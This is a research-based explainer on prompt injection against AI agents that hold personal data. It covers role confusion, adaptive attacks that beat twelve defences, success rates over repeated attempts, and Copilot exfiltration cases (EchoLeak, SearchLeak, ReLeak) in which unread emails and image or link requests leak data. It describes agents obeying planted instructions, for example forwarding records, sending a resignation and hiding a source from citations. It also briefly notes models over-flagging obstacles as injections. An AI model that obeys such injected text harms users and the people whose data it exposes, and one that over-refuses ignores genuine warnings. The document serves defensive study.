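# Protecting personal data when AI agents can be manipulated

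## How an agent with access to personal data can be turned against its user

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read data and take actions. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent runs in a loop. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes this loop as reasoning about a goal, choosing an action, observing the outcome and repeating until the task is done. People and companies now give agents access to mailboxes, calendars, patient records and payroll tables. An outsider who gets the right text in front of such an agent can sometimes make it hand over the data. Security researchers call this text a prompt injection. Nobody has found a way to rule it out inside the model, so protecting personal data requires assuming that some manipulation will succeed and designing the rest of the system accordingly.

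### One request, step by step

Take an inbox assistant that can read its user's mail and files, search the web and send messages. The user asks it to summarise the day's mail.

The program that runs the assistant first assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model will process at once. This includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the user's sentence. The model then outputs a tool call, which is text containing the name of the mail-reading tool and today's date. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself, so the surrounding program logs in with the user's credentials, fetches the messages and adds them to the context. Then it runs the model again over everything so far. The next output might be another tool call, such as one to open an attachment, or it might be the summary, which ends the loop. *An Empirical Study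 of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes typical agents in this way, with a controller that combines prompts, history, tool calls and tool results, all of which the model processes as text.

Suppose a stranger sends one of the day's messages, telling the assistant to find the user's medical letters and forward them to an address the stranger supplies. Once the mail tool returns the messages, the context contains both the user's request and the stranger's. If the model then outputs a search for medical letters, the program runs it and adds the letters to the context. If the model next outputs a call to the sending tool, the program sends the letters. The loop can still go on to produce a good summary. The attack requires no stolen password, and every tool works as designed.

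OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents nearly the same scenario as a hypothetical, with tax documents in place of medical letters. It also describes an attack that worked in testing. OpenAI had trained a model to search for injections against its browser agent, and the model generated an email containing one. The email was already in the inbox when the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

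An ordinary email can also lead an agent to break its instructions, with no attacker involved. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email client that used a small Microsoft model. The model was told to summarise some emails and never act on requests in them. One email, about a team-building event, asked for a reply to confirm, and the model called the function for sending email.

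Injection is direct when the attacker's text arrives in the user's own turn, and indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads while working, as with the stranger's email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection, demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot, and listed assistants that read and send mail among the likely targets. Jailbreaking is a different problem, in which someone tries to get a model to produce content that its maker trained it to refuse. Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore injection, because they see an embarrassing answer about napalm as the model vendor's problem and not theirs.

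### Why the model has no dependable boundary

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data (retrieved documents, web pages, tool results and memory). Developers intend the model to follow s and u and to use d only as information. In the vendors' own documents, as they summarise them, tool results and web pages have no authority. The stranger's email belongs to d, so the model should not follow any instructions in it.

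This three-part structure describes what developers want, but the model receives one long sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), with labels marking where each part begins, and computes the next token from all of them together. The labels are also tokens, which training has taught the model to take into account. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much the labels affect the way a model represents text. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity alone, which label a passage carried. They then applied the classifier to text whose style and label disagreed. Style had more influence than the label, so text that sounded like a user registered as user text even under the label for tool results. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success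 rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Zverev and colleagues had earlier proposed a way to score how well a model separates instructions from data. They take a task, such as judging the sentiment of a passage, and insert an unrelated question with a one-word answer, such as what a group of crows is called ("murder"), either among the instructions or in the passage. Among the cases where the model answers the question when it is an instruction, the score is the share in which it doesn't answer when the question is in the passage. Nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, and bigger models did no better than small ones. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also helped to write the test. Fine-tuning raised the average score of seven open models to 95.5%, but they then answered only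 50% of the questions they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%.

Those models are long out of date, and newer ones resist crude attacks much better. In one agent experiment by Ye and colleagues, plain injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. When the researchers adapted the attack to exploit the confusion between style and label, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from recognising familiar attacks, which is weaker protection than identifying where a piece of text came from.

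Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it could not. Imagine an observer who sees only the model's internal representation of some text and has to guess whether the source was trusted or untrusted, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate anyone could achieve is

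P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap at all. Any overlap leaves some error. At the model's input the overlap is obvious, since the word "forward" becomes the same list of numbers whether the user or the stranger wrote it. For the deeper layers Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. That is a real gap in the argument, though the measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest the assumption is a fair one for current models. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, attack the input problem directly by giving data tokens separate representations, but the two kinds of token still mix in the layers above.

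The theorem also shows only that perfect prevention is impossible, not how often a good model will fail. Its exemptions matter more to a system designer than its conclusion, because it does not apply where a mechanism outside the model controls whether a tool call goes ahead.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database may run it. This is SQL injection, and Willison named prompt injection after it. Developers know how to prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, in which they fix the structure of the command first and leave a gap for the visitor's input. Whatever goes into the gap can only be a value, such as a surname to look up.

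A developer can safely reserve a gap for data in an SQL query because, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, SQL has a grammar and a parser that can tell code from data. Natural language has nothing equivalent. The developer of the inbox assistant can put markers around the mail and state that nothing inside counts as an instruction, but the model still has to process the meaning of the mail to summarise it. "Please send me the signed form by Friday" is both an instruction and something the summary should list as a task for the user. Unlike a surname field in a query, an email can also contain instructions that the user wants followed. Users say things like "do whatever Anna asks in her email", and the definition of correct behaviour in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*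 (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows for users who delegate trust in this way.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous because it leads developers to expect a fix. The post instead proposes an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so developers can only limit the damage it can do.

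Markers and warnings still have some use. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls them good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, which seems about right. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of twelve published defences in which attackers who knew the defence in place beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

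### Injected instructions, false data and ordinary deception

A stranger can also manipulate the assistant without giving it orders, by planting false information that it later uses to carry out the user's own instructions. Suppose the stranger writes to the user that her clinic has a new address for medical records. A week later, she asks the assistant to send the clinic her latest letters. The assistant looks up the address in her mail and sends the letters to the stranger.

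Ordinary deception works on an agent much as it does on a human secretary. The stranger poses as a nurse who needs the letters before tomorrow's operation, so the request looks like one the user would want to grant. In practice, attackers combine these methods. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email from a 2025 attack that outside researchers reported. The email looks like a routine follow-up on a restructuring, with action items, and mentions in passing that the recipient's assistant is fully authorised to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a compliance system. In tests, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for research on the day's emails. OpenAI concludes that detecting such a message amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

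The distinction matters because different defences cover different cases. A filter for hidden commands would miss the message about the clinic's new address, which contains none. A rule that medical letters may go only to addresses the user has confirmed would stop both that attack and the stranger's cruder one. Some manipulation also gets past rules about actions. Qu and colleagues use "judgment integrity" for the requirement that adding text irrelevant to the right answer should not change an agent's decision. In their example, a paper-reviewing agent violates this requirement by giving a better review because the paper contains self-praise. Restricting tool calls does not prevent this, since a slanted review involves no forbidden call. An inbox assistant would fail in a similar way if it played down an urgent letter in its summary.

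### What the attacker controls, and whose data is at stake

Narisetty and colleagues set out a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker, that is now common in this research. The attacker controls at least one source of untrusted content, knows how the system and its defences work, and can refine the attack by trial and error. The attacker cannot alter the model itself or the code that enforces the rules. Only the system prompt and the user's own input count as trusted. To control a source of untrusted content for the inbox assistant, an attacker needs only the user's email address.

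Damianakis and Psounis assume a slightly weaker attacker, who knows what kind of assistant they are attacking but not the exact wording of its system prompt. Designers are safer assuming the stronger attacker, since an attacker can often sign up for the same product and practice on a private account.

The common model assumes that tools are trustworthy. Qu and colleagues dispute this because many users now install add-ons from public marketplaces. They cite a campaign that planted over 1,000 malicious add-ons in a single marketplace, and an audit of 42,447 add-ons that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. The inbox example makes the same assumption and treats vetting and isolating tools as a separate task.

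The defender must protect both the confidentiality of the data the agent can reach and the integrity of its actions, so that it sends, deletes and pays only as the user intends. Confidentiality can fail even when the action looks right. In another example from Qu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate. The agent emails the right person, but a line planted in a log file makes it copy secret credentials into the report.

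An agent with access to a user's mailbox can also expose other people's data, because other people wrote most of what is in it. Medical letters name doctors and perhaps relatives, and a friend who wrote about a divorce never agreed to have an AI agent read it. In the attack that OpenAI describes, the name and address belonged to a new employee, while the agent was working for someone else at the company. A user can accept this risk for herself but not for everyone who has written to her, and data protection law gives those people rights of their own.

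### The three conditions for data theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the most widely used shorthand for when an agent becomes dangerous. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- an outgoing channel, meaning any route by which data can leave the system.

The inbox assistant meets all three conditions. Access to the mailbox is enough for the first two, because it holds the medical letters and anyone can write to it. Some outgoing channels are easy to overlook. Besides email, any web request can carry data in the web address, including requests made when an image loads or the user clicks a link. A developer who removed the sending tool but kept web access would therefore still leave the stranger a way to get the letters out.

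There is good practical evidence that the outgoing channel is the condition to remove. Willison lists fourteen products and features in which people found this kind of theft between April 2023 and February 2025, and mentions newer cases such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. The models still followed instructions in the content they read, but could no longer send out the data they had collected. Users who combine tools from different suppliers have no vendor to block that channel for them.

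The three conditions cover only theft, so an agent with no outgoing channel can still delete mail or give its user a false summary. Checking each session separately can also miss a theft, because, as Lahjouji and Colaco note, what an agent stores in one session can surface in another. Private data from Monday might be sent out through an outgoing channel on Thursday, even though neither session met all three conditions.

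### Least privilege and the four design tasks

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the access its present task needs. An agent summarising today's mail needs to read today's messages, but it doesn't need the file store, the web or the sending tool. Without those, the stranger's email is just an odd item in the summary. According to Lahjouji and Colaco, agents commonly break the principle by holding broader permissions than any single task requires. The principle is hard to follow because people want one assistant for everything, and somebody or something has to translate each casual request into a list of permissions. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges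 should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an agent processing a stranger's email couldn't send mail from the user's account, because the stranger isn't allowed to.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle behind general security standards as identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For an agent that handles personal data, the practical work consists of four tasks.

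Authorisation settles which actions the agent may take and which need the user's explicit consent first. Ordinary program code should enforce these limits, because an attacker can persuade the model to ignore them. Minimisation keeps data that the task does not need away from the agent, because an assistant that never loads the medical letters cannot forward them. Monitoring means recording what the agent does and detecting unusual behaviour. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls can give early warning. Recovery means revoking the agent's access, removing planted text from its memory, reversing actions where possible, and telling the people whose letters were forwarded.

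## Twelve defences tested by attackers who knew how they worked

Model-level defences against prompt injection rely on a model to resist or recognise the attack. A developer can warn the model about planted instructions, train it to ignore them, or use a second model to screen whatever comes in. Researchers who propose these defences have often reported attack success rates (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they wanted) close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve such defences with attacks designed around how each one worked. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The research team included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who have no obvious interest in making models look weak.

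### What the defences do

Three of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to keep the model focused on it. RPO searches automatically for protective wording. StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers instead train the model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also resist new ones.

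Four more defences are detectors, separate classifiers that read the model's inputs or outputs and block anything suspicious. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks. Google does not disclose how its detector, Model Armor, works.

Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker supposedly does not know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably taken over the model. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarise what the tools returned. If an inbox assistant tries to forward medical letters in both runs, the user's request can't be the cause, so MELON flags the mail as containing an injection.

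| Defence | Approach | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | 98% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| Protect AI | Detector | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
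| Data Sentinel | Secret key | 100% |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

RPO and Circuit Breakers address jailbreaks, and Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against injection. They generally used the same test as each defence's developers, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences. For instance, StruQ's test only measures whether an attacker can make the model print a set phrase, whereas MetaSecAlign's involves an agent with tools.

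### How the attackers searched

In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design and refine the attack. Nasr and colleagues ran theirs as a loop in which the attacker proposed candidate texts, scored each by how far it moved the system towards the attacker's goal, and used the best to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model wrote the candidates, and the researchers kept adjusting its weights to improve its attacks. In another, a language model rewrote the most promising candidates over many generations. A version that calculated changes to the text from the target model's internal workings was unreliable. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences by hand.

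The human competitors did best, succeeding 100% of the time on a selected set of scenarios and defences, compared with 69% for the automated search. A scenario counted as beaten if any competitor beat it, so a lone attacker would presumably do worse, but a defender on the open internet faces many attackers. In image recognition, where much of this research began, simple algorithms fool classifiers far more reliably than people can, so surviving the best algorithm is a serious test. With language models, a defence can survive the automated search and still fail against a person.

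The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether anyone could break each defence at all, so the success rates are a poor guide to what an ordinary criminal would achieve on a small budget. They also gave the automated search access to the detectors' confidence scores, which a company can hide from outsiders. Even allowing for both points, the defences were weak. The competitors had only limited information and still got 123 injections past the detectors at the strictest setting. Against MELON, the search reached a 76% success rate without any knowledge of the defence, because it happened to find texts that misled the agent in the first run and did nothing in the second. Knowing how MELON worked added about 19 percentage points.

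### Why the published rates were so low

AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants prompt injections in an agent's simulated office work. The standard attacks on it succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the published figure for MetaSecAlign was 2%. When Nasr and colleagues changed only the attacks, the success rate against the same defences rose above 95%.

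Testing a defence on a fixed set of attacks measures the average success rate of texts written earlier, usually against older models. An attacker needs only one text that works and can keep searching for it. A defence can therefore stop almost every attack in the set while many similar ones still work. This is more likely when developers build the defence from examples like those in the set, since the model may learn to recognise little else. In most machine learning, a model that has partly memorised its training data is still somewhat useful on new data, but an attacker will deliberately search for inputs on which it fails.

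Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%. Narisetty and colleagues describe a detector called Attention Tracker that separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. On a different benchmark it missed 69% of attacks, and once the attackers added separator characters it missed every attack.

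Stopping the test too early has a similar effect. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads the defender's earlier replies and changes its approach each round, while the defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the attacker succeeded between 0% and 1% of the time. An inbox assistant that starts each day with an empty context is in the defender's position, because it doesn't remember the strange message that failed yesterday.

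### What goes wrong with training and with detectors

The attacks on StruQ and similar defences mostly worked by impersonating messages from the system itself, which have more authority than the mail or web page containing the attack. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a text's style influences models more than its label does. Training on a stock of old attacks does not fix this. Nasr and colleagues point to the same failure in image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks never gave lasting protection. The only training that gave real robustness there included a search for new attacks during training, and it protected only against the kinds of attack the search covered.

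Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like routine office messages, such as a note about a new record-keeping policy. A detector strict enough to block such a note will also block a lot of real office mail. Suppose that one message in 10,000 carries an attack and that a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Even if it catches every attack, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for each one, and someone will soon make it less strict. The attacks also got past several detectors used together. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, since they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

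### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, succeeded much more often when the attacker had more attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for indirect injection in coding environments, measured with an adaptive attack tool made by the security company Gray Swan. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

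If every attempt had the same chance p of success, whatever happened in the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p = 0.047, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual rate is a little lower after ten attempts and much lower after a hundred, so the attempts cannot have been independent.

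One explanation is that some targets are harder to break than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%. The average success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, which is almost exactly what Anthropic reported. Other splits would fit too, and a target that survives a hundred attempts may still be broken in the next thousand. If something like this is right, the single-attempt rate overstates the danger to the hard targets and understates the danger to the easy ones, which an attacker with a hundred attempts will almost certainly break.

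The other explanation is that the attacker ran short of new approaches and spent its later attempts on variations of ones that had already failed. In that case, the 63% partly reflects the limits of one attack tool, and a more inventive attacker would exceed it. The published figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, but the gap between automated search and human competitors in the tests by Nasr and colleagues is a reason to take the second seriously.

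The calculation is simpler for a company running an assistant for many people. Suppose its assistants read ten million messages a day, and one in 10,000 carries a competent attack. That makes 1,000 attacks a day. At a success rate of 4.7%, the company should expect about 47 to succeed, whether or not the attempts are independent. A model that cut the rate to 0.1% would be a great improvement, but a stranger would still obtain somebody's medical letters, or whatever else the mailbox held, once a day on average.

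When attempts depend on one another, successful attacks can come in clusters. An attacker who uses a practice account to find a text that works can send it to every user of the same assistant, and the average success rate does not apply to that text. A company might therefore see no thefts for a month and then thousands in an afternoon.

### What newer models achieve

Resistance has improved unevenly since Opus 4.5. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safety report released with the model in February 2026, reports a 0% attack success rate over 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance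 of success, the cumulative rate would have passed 99% by the 24th, so again some targets resisted repeated attacks or the attacker repeated itself. An assistant that uses a browser on a person's behalf is much more like the graphical case than the coding one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, cites its adaptive-attack success rate in coding as 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. The practical meaning of this fivefold improvement depends on what the percentage measures. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If attackers broke only 0.41% of scenarios in 200 attempts, the model is much safer than that.

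OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) accompanied an update in October. A Chinese news report on the card, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives resistance scores for indirect injection of 97.13% for Sol, the paid model, and 95.80% for Luna, the free one. If these are shares of attacks resisted, roughly 3% got through to Sol and 4% to Luna. Both models scored above 99.7% on a separate test of whether they prioritise higher-ranking instructions.

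These percentages are not comparable across companies because the attackers, tasks and number of attempts differ. They also go out of date quickly, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 appeared less than three months after the one for Fable 5. Someone choosing a model to handle personal data would do better to look for a test on the kind of interface they plan to use, with many attempts by an attacker who knows the safeguards.

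### The developers' case for improving the model

Developers argue that better models stop most attacks, make the rest harder and improve with each release, though they do not claim that their models are immune. The figures support all three points. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is safer as an agent than Sonnet 4.6, most clearly in resisting injection. An attacker who once needed a single email may now need dozens. The model is also the only defence that can help when the harm involves no forbidden action, as when planted text slants a summary.

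OpenAI has also changed how it trains models to resist attacks, which answers part of the criticism. In *GPT-Red* (2026), the company admits that its latest models do so well on the commonly used tests that the tests no longer reveal much. It trained a model, GPT-Red, to find attacks through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other, and it uses those attacks to strengthen its other models before release. This is much closer to the training that worked for image recognition than training on a stock of old attacks would be.

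The October scores call for caution for the same reason. 鲍 reports that OpenAI used the GPT-Red method in its injection tests. A model trained against an attacker should do well against that attacker, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would handle a person who thinks differently. There are also signs that models can become too suspicious. In separate tests of whether the models respect warnings, OpenAI found that they sometimes mistook an obstacle in the test for an injection. An assistant that made this mistake in real use might ignore a genuine security warning.

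OpenAI does not expect training to eliminate injection, which it says is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Narisetty and colleagues read that statement as a concession about what the model layer can do. Attack success rates could still fall for years. A company can expect next year's model to be harder to manipulate and still have no date after which it could safely rely on that model alone to protect a mailbox.

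### What "cannot be assumed immune" means

Saying that a model cannot be assumed immune means that nobody has shown it will refuse every attack. Good test results do not change this. If the 0% for Opus 4.6 in coding came from a total of 200 independent attempts, attacks with a true success rate of 1.5% would still all fail about one time in twenty. That calculation covers only attacks like the ones in the test. Nasr and colleagues make the general point that the most testers can do is try hard to break a defence and fail.

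Narisetty and colleagues accept that model-level defences offer no guarantee, but reject the claim that such defences always fail. The lack of a guarantee does not mean that most attacks succeed or that all models are equally easy to fool. A company choosing between two otherwise similar models should pick the more resistant one and still plan for some attack to get through.

These results also don't prove that enforcement outside the model works, because none of the twelve defences was ordinary program code that allows or blocks an agent's actions regardless of whether the model has been manipulated. Reported attack success rates for such systems, including CaMeL and Progent, are very low, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of those rates also come from fixed sets of attacks. Small-scale adaptive tests of Progent have begun. There is good reason to expect program code to hold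 up better, because it gives an attacker no classifier to fool. But several of the twelve defences were also once expected to hold up better, based on tests with fixed sets of attacks.

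## Microsoft 365 Copilot: data theft by email in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers that answers questions using their employer's mail, files and chats. Microsoft protects it with both model-level defences and ordinary code that limits where data can go, so its record shows how well both work in a commercial product. Between June 2025 and December 2026, two teams of security researchers published five attacks that let an outsider steal data through Copilot. Four needed only an email that the victim never opened. Microsoft has fixed all five, and the researchers knew of no real thefts.

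| Attack | Published | What the victim did | How the data left | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Image request, passed on by Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Clicked a link to a Microsoft site | Image request, passed on by Bing | By mid-June 2026 |
| ReLeak: Bing | December 2026 | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Image request, passed on by Bing | 15 November 2026 |
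| ReLeak: documents | December 2026 | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Link in a file that Copilot saved | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak: sandbox | December 2026 | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Code that Copilot ran | 17 September 2026 |

### Why an unread email is enough

Before Copilot's model answers a question, a search program looks for relevant material and copies the best matches into the model's context. The program searches the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). It can retrieve an email even if the user hasn't opened it.

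Suppose an employee asks Copilot how much parental leave she can take. If a stranger has sent her an email about leave policy, Copilot may retrieve it as one of the best matches for her question, and any instructions in the email then reach the model while it is handling a legitimate request. Copilot works with her permissions, so it can look up anything she could look up herself. Telling staff not to open suspicious mail does not help, and Ravia knew of no setting that would have let an administrator prevent the attack.

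The attacker does need the email to match a question. Many search programs of this kind turn every passage and every question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and rank the passages by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where q is the embedding of the question and d that of the passage. A score near 1 usually means that the two are about the same subject. An email on one subject would match only a few questions, so Ravia's team made theirs cover many everyday office subjects. Microsoft doesn't publish how Copilot's search works, and the team could not confirm that it uses embeddings, but Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics.

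### Why images, links and code count as outgoing channels

To show a picture stored on another computer, a browser sends that computer a request containing the picture's web address, which can include almost any text. If a manipulated model writes a login code into the address of a picture on the attacker's server, the browser sends the code when it requests the picture, and the attacker finds it in the server's log. This works even if the picture doesn't exist. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it.

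Code is a more flexible channel. Copilot can write and run Python in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. If code in the sandbox can reach the internet, it can send out whatever data the model gave it. A saved document can also be a channel if another program later processes it and follows an address inside it.

People would not normally call any of this sending a message, so a rule that Copilot must ask before it sends an email leaves all of these channels open.

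### EchoLeak, June 2025

Aim Labs, Ravia's team at the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. An attacker could take anything in the model's context, including earlier parts of the conversation and any files the search had found.

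The team got past all four protections. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but the email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested also struggled with text that looked like routine office mail. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed some ways of writing a link, and the same gap let images through.

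The browser enforced the next protection, a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a permitted Teams service would fetch content from any address it received, so the browser could send its request through Teams to the attacker's server. Finally, Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have drawn the user's attention to the strange email. The email contained an instruction to its reader not to refer to it, and Copilot left it out of the citations.

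Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation directs the model to data inside it. This is the confused deputy problem, and Ravia makes a similar comparison. The broken filter and the exploitable Teams service were ordinary web bugs that mattered because the model followed instructions from an outsider.

### SearchLeak, June 2026

A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, described an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of the product that searches company data. The search page's web address can contain a search query, and Copilot treated that text as instructions. An attacker could therefore send someone a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and one click would make Copilot search that person's mail. Varonis had already found this trick in the personal version of Copilot and was surprised that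 it worked in the enterprise version.

The injected text arrived as a request from the user, although she had not written it. Marking retrieved emails and web pages as untrusted would not have stopped the attack, because it did not depend on them.

Microsoft tried to block dangerous output by converting Copilot's answer so that the browser would show any image instruction as plain text. But the conversion ran only after Copilot had finished writing, and the browser displayed the answer as it came in, so the image request had already gone out. The content security policy still limited where the browser could load images from, but it allowed Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from addresses that people give it. The browser sent its request to Bing, and Bing's servers, which the policy doesn't cover, contacted the attacker's server.

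Bing was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025. After EchoLeak, Microsoft had a year to check that list for other services that would fetch an address on request, and could have found Bing that way.

The demonstration stole only the title of an email, but titles often contain one-time login codes, and Copilot could search calendars, meeting notes, salary files and anything else the victim could access. Microsoft labelled the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, critical, but the numerical scores were lower, at 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of anyone exploiting it.

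### ReLeak, December 2026

The network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team behind EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team published three more attacks, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel to EchoLeak. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's defences against injection failed to block any of them. Each attack begins like EchoLeak, with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question, but the three differ in how they get the data out.

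One attack (CVE-2026-124115) used an image request passed on by Bing, much as SearchLeak had, but did not require a click. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak, so the fix must have left the same Bing service, or a similar one, usable as a relay.

Another vulnerability (CVE-2026-124132) involved Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. A manipulated Copilot saved a document containing a link with confidential data in its address, and Microsoft's background processing in OneDrive and SharePoint then sent the data out. In tests reported in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the document. Monitoring only the conversation would therefore have missed the transfer. The browser's list of permitted domains could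 not block it because no browser was involved.

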